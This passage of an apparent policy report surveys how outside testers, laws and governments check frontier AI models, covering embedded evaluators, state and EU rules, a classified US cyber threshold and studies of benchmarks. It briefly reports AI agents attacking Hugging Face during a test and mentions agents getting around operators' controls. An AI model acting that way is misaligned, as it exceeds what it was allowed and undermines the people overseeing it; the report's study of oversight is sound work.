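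The publication terms give Apollo some protection. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

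Most of this work has little to do with dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they concern what models tend to do and whether the company would notice. Transluce comes closest to testing transfer, because its staff will examine tests that OpenAI wrote, but those tests cover deception and similar behaviour, not skill with weapons or hacking. An evaluator with the same access could rerun a company's biology or cyber tests and publish its scores alongside the company's, which would be far more informative about transfer than another independent opinion.

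It is too early to judge the results, because Apollo's four months will run until about March 2027. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists ways such projects could fail, including poor access, too few resources and findings that have little influence on the company's decisions. The last would be the hardest to detect from outside, since a company can publish a critical report without acting on it.

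### Conclusions from selected cases

These two cases show what is possible, even if neither is typical. METR's review shows that an outsider with confidential material can find an error in a developer's account of its evidence, and that a company will sometimes let the outsider publish the finding. The tests of Mythos Preview show that a government institute can build its own demanding cyber tests and run them on an unreleased model.

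Readers can't tell from the published cases how often outsiders agree with developers, because companies influence which reviews take place and which are made public. Suppose outsiders agree with the developer in 60 of 100 reviews. If companies allow all 60 to be published but only half of the 40 disagreements, the public sees agreement in 60 of 80 reviews, or 75%. If they allow only one in ten disagreements, the public sees agreement in 94%. A company can also choose a sympathetic reviewer or offer only its safest model, which would raise the rate of agreement even if every review were published.

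Outside tests may have influenced more decisions than the public record shows, because secrecy can hide cases where a developer changed its mind. If an institute privately warned a company and the company delayed a release, both might prefer to keep quiet, the institute to protect a weapons secret and the company to protect its reputation.

Listing each outside test publicly before it starts would reduce the problem without revealing anything dangerous. An entry would need only the model, the tester, the subject and the due date for a result. METR's review of the research-automation report had a simple form of this protection. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

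## How governments cite, check or replace developers' tests

When a law relies on developers' tests, officials and courts have to act on results that they did not produce and may not like. Laws are therefore better evidence that governments accept these tests than the joint exercises, whose scores had no consequences. They still need careful reading, because a legislature can accept a company's report without accepting the test behind it, or require testing without specifying which test.

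Governments encouraged companies to write their own rules before any law required it. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so eight of the twenty companies had not published one. The main official rules now divide the work as follows.

| Rule | Who writes the test | Who sets the dangerous level | Who judges the developer or model |
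|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | State officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer | An outside auditor, from 2028, and state officials |
| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | The developer, with "state of the art" methods | The developer, subject to review | The European Commission |
| US executive order 14409 | Federal agencies | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The director of the NSA |

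### Holding companies to their own frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 34 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13), or 1.02 × 10^26, just above the law's threshold. Anyone with the company's records would get much the same figure, so this measure transfers easily, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

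The act relies on developers to assess danger, which is harder to measure. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines capability thresholds, tests models against them, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and draws on national and international standards. The act prescribes no tests or capability thresholds, but a company must comply with the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

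California lets developers set the standard and mainly enforces their adherence to it. Suppose the invented developer's model had solved thirteen of the twenty networks, one more than the threshold in its framework, and the company had released the model with ordinary safeguards. The attorney general could sue. If the company had first raised the threshold to fifteen, it would have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but the act gives the attorney general no criterion for judging whether fifteen was sensible.

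This arrangement gives companies a reason to write vague rules, because they are penalised for breaking the rules they set themselves. If a company promises extra safeguards at twelve networks, a breach can be obvious, but a prosecutor will rarely have a clear case against a company that promises an overall assessment of risk. In Porter's history, distrust pushed professions towards fixed numbers, but here the penalty may push companies away from them.

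The act also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. An honest mistake like the one METR found in Anthropic's summary of its staff survey would probably be exempt, so the rule targets deception more than weak evidence.

Employees who assess or manage these risks can report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it, and the company may not punish them for doing so. Outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients, so an employee who knew that a small mistake in the test harness had spoiled a biology test would be more clearly protected in telling the attorney general than in telling METR or Apollo Research, whose staff would understand the problem sooner.

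California sets one substantive standard of its own in its definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds quantify the kind of harm that Google DeepMind's framework calls "severe". The definition excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't dismiss the risk from its model's answers by showing that a competitor's model gives the same ones.

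In the earlier example of a trial with biology students, the definition supports comparing the new model's 30% with the 10% for 2021 tools, as OpenAI's framework does, rather than with the 28% for public AI models. The definition doesn't fit the example exactly, because its exclusion concerns information and the students also needed practical help. Even so, a company that measured only the added risk over its rivals' models would have difficulty reconciling its method with this definition.

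The legislature adopted the industry's own reporting format. Before or at release, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and a system card containing this information is enough. The legislature complained in the act that some developers' reports were not "consistent and sufficient", and called for standardised and objective reporting. However, a summary can meet the legal requirement without most of the items on the STREAM checklist, such as the number of runs or the elicitation methods. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

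Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The act exempts these summaries from public records requests and does not require the office to rerun any tests.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law and New York's amended RAISE Act as following the same core template as California's earlier law. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have asked whether the company's threshold was reasonable. The amendments replaced that approach with duties like California's, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging national standard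 for transparency in these state laws, but none of the three states has chosen a dangerous-capability test.

Governments can also sue developers over harm caused during testing. In California's first big lawsuit of this kind, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack its agents had carried out on Hugging Face during a test. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

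A nuisance claim doesn't depend on what a company promised in its framework. If the case goes to trial, the court may have to decide how securely a developer should run a dangerous test, and OpenAI's reply suggests that it will defend itself partly by citing what other developers do. The court could then make industry practice a legal standard, without any legislature having adopted it, or set a stricter one.

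### Auditors and their criteria

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers, which California and New York do not. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois law the first in the United States with this requirement. From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer complied and make recommendations.

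Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification, but the audits will verify a company's conduct much more than its tests. Because the law follows California's so closely, the auditor will mostly compare a company's behaviour with the company's own framework. In the invented case, the auditor could confirm that the developer ran all twenty networks, allowed three attempts at each and applied the safeguards that go with a score of nine. An auditor who thought the threshold should be six could recommend a change, but the company would still have complied.

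According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained in May that the state's AI bill would let his neighbour act as an auditor. Amendments then specified who may do audits, what an audit should include and how auditors must protect company secrets. Ninia Linero of the industry group TechNet still objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations".

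Her objection has some force, but companies can largely control how subjective the audit is. An auditor can check a promise about twelve networks almost mechanically, but checking a promise to weigh all the evidence and keep risk acceptably low requires deciding what is acceptable. That is the expert judgement that proved so hard to transfer in Anthropic's biology exercise. Developers who want predictable audits can write more precise frameworks, so Illinois may give companies a reason to be precise that California's penalties don't.

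The audits will also come too late for many decisions. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so a yearly audit might cover three models that are already in use. It could find that a company habitually skipped a step, but it would rarely affect the release of a particular model.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would have proposed its own plan for reducing risk, and developers with a certificate would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, another California bill introduced that year, proposed a state register in which AI auditors would enrol and a way for people to report misconduct.

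Under SB 813's original design, the auditor would have judged a company against the certifier's state-approved criteria instead of the company's own. This would have moved only some authority away from developers, because they could have chosen among certifiers. If one certifier set the limit in the invented test at six networks, another at twelve and a third at fifteen, a company that scored nine would have had a reason to avoid the first. The attorney general would have needed enough expertise to reject a certifier whose limit was too generous. AB 1405's register would have helped to exclude dishonest auditors, but it would not have helped honest ones decide where the limit should be.

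The federal government has arranged a weaker kind of audit through its voluntary White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and six companies agreed to a timetable on 3 December. The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

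Each company may therefore hire its auditor a month before the standards are due, and the White House describes those standards as internal. The auditors will also mainly check whether models behave as intended, for example whether they enter computer systems in unexpected ways, rather than how much a model could help a criminal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI already presents its agreements with embedded evaluators as supporting its commitments under the accord. OpenAI is thus helping to decide what counts as fulfilling its promise to the government.

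### The state of the art in European law

The EU regulates the tests more closely than California does. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk" using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's figure.

Testers can standardise a protocol only if they stop changing it for a while, but the best elicitation methods change with every generation of models. Developers do not yet have a finished protocol to follow, and NIST's drafts show that even simple automated benchmarks lack settled practices. Some researchers think policymakers wrongly treat evaluations as if they were already standards.

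Until European standards bodies produce a formal standard, companies can sign the code of practice for general-purpose models and use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that don't sign have to satisfy the European Commission in some other way. Under the code's safety chapter, evaluations should have internal validity (the result isn't caused by a fault in the test) and external validity (the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test). They should also be reproducible.

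The code is stricter about elicitation than many of the companies' own frameworks. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match what realistic attackers could achieve with the model. The Commission could therefore change a result even if the company keeps its own threshold. The invented developer, for example, allowed three attempts at each network and scored nine, below its limit of twelve. If the Commission concluded that a determined criminal would make ten attempts, the expected score would rise to about seventeen, well over the limit.

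Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. The code exempts a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. It also exempts a company that looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none, but the company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Both exceptions are reasonable, but they could cover a large share of releases. A developer that made comparisons like Anthropic's for Opus 5 repeatedly could release several models in a row without an independent test. Few evaluators have the skills to run biology or advanced cyber tests. The code does require signatories to give testers suitable access and time, but it does not specify the level of access.

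At first, developers will mostly decide what "state of the art" means. The code describes best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront of research that goes beyond best practice. Academics and government institutes can advance this research, but they often lack access to the newest models, so the companies that the Commission regulates will do much of it.

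The Commission then decides whether a particular company has met the standard, and the EU's courts can review its decisions. Once the European standards bodies publish a formal standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply, and authority will shift to the committees that wrote it. Company engineers usually take a large part in such committees, since they know the subject and their employers can pay for their time.

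Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these rules and test models itself. It can test a model when the company's documents aren't enough to determine whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific advisory panel. It can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other means, including access to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

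The EU's sanctions are also far larger than California's. The EU could fine a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion up to 3% of that, or $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A large company may commit more than one violation, but it would take 600 at the maximum penalty to reach the same sum. A developer can treat California's penalty, though perhaps not the publicity, as a cost of business, but it could hardly treat the EU's that way.

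The power to test does not guarantee a convincing result. Suppose the Commission's experts get a score of seventeen and the company insists on nine. The company could say that ten attempts are unrealistic, or that the Commission's harness let the model exploit a fault. If the dispute went to court, judges would face the experimenters' regress and have to choose between two groups of experts. The AI Office has some practice, since it ran some of the joint cyber tests in July 2025. Its position would be stronger if it asked each company to agree on a calibration check before testing began, as Franklin's account of the gravitational-wave dispute in effect recommends.

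### An American test with a secret threshold

The US government has gone furthest in replacing the developers' standard, though only for cyberattacks. Executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days from 2 June to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, consulting NIST among others.

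The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The designation identifies models that the government would like to see early, but does not oblige the developer to add safeguards. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

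The director of the NSA makes the decisive judgement after consulting other officials. The sentence that gives the director this role could cover only the threshold, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it also covers the designation of individual models. Under that reading, the same official sets the standard and applies it.

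The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, according to a White House official cited in Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, while the benchmarks and thresholds remained classified. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

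The agencies have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. The questions could leak into training data, and realistic tasks might reveal software flaws that the NSA knows about. But the agencies could publish the threshold for a covered model, such as the ability to take over a well-defended company network without help, and tell attackers little. While the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is stricter or looser than the government's threshold.

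Developers that take part could learn more about the secret threshold than the public does. Suppose a company submits two models, which scored 40% and 55% on its own cyber test, and the government designates only the second. If the government's test ranks models in the same order as the company's, the threshold corresponds to a score between 40% and 55% on the company's test. Each further submission can narrow the range. The company could therefore calibrate its own test without seeing any classified tasks. The order also allows officials to share assessments with developers where appropriate. A newcomer or a university would have no such results to learn from.

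Errors are a bigger problem when a test is secret. The joint maths exercise showed that a faulty test can produce a believable score, and that the fault can go unnoticed until testers compare their logs. If the NSA's harness cuts models off too early, a dangerous model may escape designation and no other tester will notice. The NSA might also be tempted to set the threshold low, because it spies on foreign computer networks and a designation can bring early access to a model that is good at breaking into them. However, the order requires limits on how the government uses the models.

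Mingyan Liu, who proposed the federation, makes a similar objection about unchecked authority and suggests two changes. First, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with the right clearances, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Second, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

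The research centres would make it easier to catch technical errors, because a second team could rerun the classified tests without making them public. They would do less to limit the NSA's authority. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage, but a centre that relies on Defense Department contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that its threshold is wrong. A panel that included a British or Canadian government tester might be more independent, if all sides accepted the security risk. Publishing criteria for trusted partners seems easier to defend, because it would reveal nothing about the test.

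The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. Developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short. The longest American review lasts 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, which is close to the 20-working-day minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would also make those systems attractive to thieves.

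The order exists alongside older testing agreements between the center at NIST and five developers. The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they provided no public transparency about the tests. The agreements show that companies will let a government tester in, but not whether either side accepted the other's results.

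Participation is also not always a free choice in practice. According to the same analysis, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A company that knows officials can do this has a strong reason to volunteer, so high participation would be weak evidence that developers think the secret benchmark is good.

By contrast, the government has published its guidance on accidents during testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, from preparation to reporting, for cases in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls. Members of NIST's consortium commented on the practices, so the NSA can work with outsiders on public standards when the subject allows it. The order sets up no government benchmark for biological and chemical weapons, and thresholds such as Anthropic's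 CB-2 remain the companies' own.

### Access and recognition across borders

A government could save a lot of work by accepting results from another country's testers. Those testers first need access to the model, and events in 2026 showed how easily another government can interfere with that access. In September, journalists reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. According to the Indian Express, the UK institute said in a letter published that month that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1.

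In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan described a relationship with the US built on trust, though he warned that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By November, the institute had tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, so whatever had kept it from testing Mythos 5.1 no longer applied to Anthropic's next model.

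A request to wait can do nearly as much damage as a refusal. Suppose a company finishes a model 40 days before its planned release and the American review takes the full 30 days. If British testers have to wait until it ends, they have ten days left, or about seven working days. Their score is then more likely to be too low, and the American government will have influenced it without seeing the test.

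The EU is less exposed than Britain to losing access, because companies want to sell in its market and it can fine those that refuse access, whereas Britain has only voluntary agreements. But the EU's position is strongest once a model is on sale there, so the Commission would have little to test if the US government asked a company to delay a European release.

Britain is trying to gain influence through the quality of its advice. On 12 October the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a view of the challenges facing the leading AI organisations. The title refers to developing models, which is broader than testing them. This, along with the prime minister's promise of new international standards, suggests that the institute wants to shape what developers do before outside testing begins. The institute is a research body and can't require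 companies to follow its recommendations. But they could gain legal force indirectly, because California makes companies explain how they use international standards and industry best practice, and the EU's rules refer to the state of the art.

Britain and Canada came closest to discussing recognition in October, when they renewed a partnership from 2024. In a joint statement carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they said they plan to develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". They will also share sensitive information through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

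The staff exchanges may be the most useful part, because a Canadian who spends six months with British testers could learn habits that aren't written in any guide, as visitors did at the laser laboratories Collins studied. But neither government has promised to accept the other's results. "Interoperable" may mean only that each can read the other's reports, and "security practices" need not include dangerous-capability tests.

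SB 53 has a more exact model for recognition, but only for reports of safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rules instead, but violates California law if it fails to meet them. The provision may soon matter, since the vice chair of President Trump's AI task force described progress on national standards for incident reporting in November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

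Officials can compare two reporting rules by reading them, but to decide whether two testers are equivalent, they would need to know how much the testers' scores usually differ. In the earlier example of testers A, B and C, single results from different testers had a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so the difference between two such results has a standard deviation of 8.5 × √2, or about 12 points. If Britain measured 50% and the threshold were 55%, a Canadian test of the same model would come out above the threshold about one time in three, assuming the differences follow a normal distribution with that standard deviation.

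Canada could reduce that risk by accepting a British finding of "below threshold" only when the score is well below the threshold. To keep the chance of a contrary Canadian result under 5%, the margin would have to be at least 1.645 × 12, or about 20 points. Canada would accept scores up to about 35% and rerun the test for any higher score. If the two institutes aligned their methods and cut the standard deviation to 3 points, the margin would shrink to about 7 points and Canada could accept scores up to 48%.

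## Who evaluates AI and who accepts their standards

The margin that Canada would need before accepting British scores protects it when testers disagree, but not when both miss the same danger because their staff trained together and share assumptions. Several researchers have studied the people who build AI tests and those who rely on them, mostly by analysing what they publish.

### The AI safety community

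Many people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities belong to the wider AI safety community. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examine how this community formed and what keeps it going. They trace it to overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the distant future matters greatly) and threats to humanity's survival. They analyse four settings where members meet and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

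They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student society, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student decides to work on AI risks, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually the student realises that this community is influencing companies, universities, the media and governments.

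On this account, the community has influence largely because its members work in so many places. Money helped too. In 2022, a fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, paid for many projects that strengthened the community. The fund collapsed later that year, but the community survived.

A shared vocabulary can also make it easier for people to work together across organisations. An official and a company engineer who both know what "elicitation" and "uplift" mean can discuss the details without first defining their terms. But shared terms can make some assumptions harder to question. People who measure danger as uplift have usually accepted that the difference one model makes to an attacker is what matters. A critic who would rather measure the effect of all models together may seem to have misunderstood the word.

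Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only one community, so their work can't show whether AI safety researchers are more closed than, for example, toxicologists, who also share textbooks, conferences and funders. None of their four sites is a testing organisation, and the British and American institutes were still new when the paper appeared. The paper was part of an openly critical special issue. A passage from the issue, included in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, blames the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists for limiting what computer scientists can say. Ahmed and colleagues may have looked harder for conformity than for dissent, though this doesn't make their observations wrong.

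*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024, found them more divided than outsiders might expect. However, the interviewer asked them to give their own views and avoid deferring to other people, so they might defer much more when a respected colleague proposes a test.

The community has also responded to outside criticism, which Longino would count in its favour. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers first focused on making models follow human intentions, then expanded into governance and the safety of whole systems after critics said they were neglecting AI's effects on society. But they still train many of their own recruits. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a separate intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and reports that applications to MATS,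 one of its training programmes, rose roughly twentyfold. More applicants could bring a wider range of views, or the programme could teach the same assumptions to more people.

### Capabilities made through testing

A community that designs tests also influences what other people think a model can do. *Constructing Capabilities* (Grill, 2024) uses methods from the sociology of technology to examine news articles, social media and research on testing. It describes capabilities as "contested constructions" because companies and their critics choose tasks, scores and demonstrations that support different claims. In December 2023, for example, Google presented its Gemini Ultra model's "general" capability as a score of 90% on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, although the word "general" covers far more than the test can show.

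Grill also calls capabilities "situated accomplishments", meaning that results depend on the user and the setting as well as the model. For example, users found that promising a chatbot a tip could improve its answers. Testers already accept part of this when they work on elicitation. But if Grill is right, a model has no single true level of ability for better elicitation to reveal, only the results that particular people get with particular tools. A capability threshold would then have to specify the person, the tools and the time available.

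The choice of scoring rule can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly, according to research Grill cites. Suppose an attack has five steps, and three successive models have a 50%, 70% and 90% chance, respectively, of completing each step. Testers who give credit for every step will report steady progress, while those who count only complete attacks will report success rates of 3%, 17% and 59% (0.5⁵, 0.7⁵ and 0.9⁵). A regulator who sees only the rates for complete attacks may not worry until the third model.

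Grill relied on public material and calls the analysis partial. The analysis is better at explaining how companies promote their products than how an institute measures hacking. A model that returns the string hidden on a test network has broken in, regardless of what anyone hoped to see. People can still dispute whether the test network resembles a real one, which is the problem of similarity that Pinch described.

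### Evaluations in place of standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) ask in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* how tests made by companies came to have public authority. They start with NIST's definition of a documentary standard as an agreed method for carrying out a technical process. Experts develop the method, and a recognised professional body typically approves it. Such a standard is technical, but its authority also depends on consensus among experts.

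Standards bodies put a lot of work into reaching that consensus. ISO, for example, has voting procedures, rules for balanced representation and policies for handling opposing views. In other fields, evaluators then check whether a product meets the agreed standard. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI developers and policymakers have reversed this order. Evaluations come first, and people talk about them as if they were agreed standards. Abdu and Jacobs call this confusion the "standards metaphor", and their argument about its effects has four steps:

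1. Companies and others create evaluations, often on their own and with little concern for conflicts of interest.
2. The language of standards makes these evaluations seem neutral, expert and equally valid for everyone.
3. If evaluations are as legitimate as standards, the people who create them must be as qualified as the people who set standards.
4. A company can therefore point to its own tests as proof of its expertise in safety, which strengthens the case for letting it regulate itself.

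One of Abdu and Jacobs's examples is OpenAI's description of its work on child safety, bias and elections. All three involve moral and political choices, but the company presents them mainly as things it can evaluate. Another is Dario Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, in which he said that testing was much less developed for AI than for planes and cars and called for funding for measurement research. They think this comparison makes evaluation look like the natural way to govern AI, while the immaturity of the tests becomes a reason to delay regulation. The comparison may have had that effect, but Amodei was right that the tests were immature, and a regulator that relied on them too early could have approved a dangerous model.

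Abdu and Jacobs concede that companies have also used ordinary standards for marketing, and have sometimes backed complicated ones to keep competitors out. They also acknowledge that, from around the 1980s, groups of private firms began to write standards faster by consulting fewer people. Making AI evaluations more like standards would therefore not be enough, and could strengthen a false impression of neutrality. They accept evaluation as a tool of government but want agreed standards to come first. They also want experts in each kind of harm, and the people affected, to help decide what to measure, with procedures that represent the public interest.

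The essay argues from selected examples, many of them about bias, privacy or marketing rather than weapons. Abdu and Jacobs don't count how often officials confuse evaluations with standards, or show that any official accepted a particular test because of the confusion. Tests and measurements have also come before agreement in other fields. Telegraph companies, for example, measured resistance in their own units for years before a committee defined the ohm. An early test does little harm if a wider group later examines it and can change it. In the invented case of the water networks, the danger would be that twelve out of twenty became the accepted limit only because nobody else had published a number.

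### AI tests that spread

Some AI tests are used well beyond the organizations that made them. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs every benchmark that 11 large developers mentioned in their main announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 appeared in only one developer's announcements.

Companies described even shared benchmarks inconsistently. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. Some developers used it as evidence of "reasoning", and xAI first presented it as a measure of "coding" and later of "cost-efficient intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standardised measurements.

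The most widely used benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. It consists of questions from an American mathematics competition for school students. People outside AI had already written the questions and settled the answers, so developers had little to argue about. This supports Abdu and Jacobs, because people agreed on the answers before the questions were used to evaluate AI.

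A benchmark can be widely used without being sound. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was among the ten most popular benchmarks of 2025, and rival companies adopted it without a standards committee. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty test cases. Baack and colleagues describe something similar with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in company announcements came after that estimate.

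The best example for dangerous capabilities is Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran together in July 2025. Academic researchers built it, and governments chose it without needing a company's authority. But they agreed only on the tasks and settings, and no government has adopted a Cybench score as the threshold for calling a model dangerous. Abdu and Jacobs therefore seem most convincing about thresholds, where companies' own criteria are still used in the absence of shared ones, and less convincing about procedures, which can be agreed more widely without a formal standards process.

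Baack and colleagues left out system cards, where companies report most of their dangerous-capability results, so their study is mainly evidence about advertising. Its figures on who wrote the benchmarks still matter for regulators. Industry employed 43.9% of the authors, universities 39.0% and governments 0.4%. Government institutes write tests too, but they keep many secret, and public bodies have had almost no part in writing the ones that companies use to describe progress to the public.

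### What safety engineers ask for

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants judge evidence differently from AI researchers. Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that AI researchers usually try to show what a system can do on average, while safety engineers have to show that particular failures will stay below an acceptable rate. For example, the target in American aviation guidance is a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour.

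Testing alone could not show that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Engineers would therefore need about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years of flying. They also analyse the design, add backup systems and check the assumptions behind their calculations.

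If a model fails a dangerous task 300 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, even if the testers elicited its full ability. At that rate, a thousand criminals who each tried once could expect up to ten successes in total.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, object to how AI laboratories set thresholds. In a 2025 paper mainly about military uses of AI, they argue that societies set acceptable levels of risk for nuclear and defence systems, and that evaluators test against those levels. They say AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established methods and terms with vaguer ones that allow more risk. They call this "safety revisionism" and want the public to decide democratically how much harm to human life is acceptable.

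Navaie is more cautious about borrowing numbers from aviation, because AI lacks the accident statistics, well-defined failures and stable behaviour that would give a figure like one in a billion a clear meaning. Navaie would instead borrow the principle that evidence should be stronger when a failure would be worse and harder to reverse. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Khlaaf and West's objection, because somebody still has to decide how strong the evidence must be. California's definition of a catastrophe, for instance, gives a number for the harm but not for its acceptable probability.

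Safety engineers also learned their criteria in a community, but they had the advantage of long experience with real accidents, which investigators could study to find out which assumptions had failed. AI researchers have little such experience with catastrophic harm, and they also seem to check each other's safety claims too rarely. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and safety. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. This was a small pilot that Navaie coded alone, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs from zero to about 28%. Because it covered research papers, it provides little evidence about the tests that institutes run before a release.

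### Shared staff and shared money

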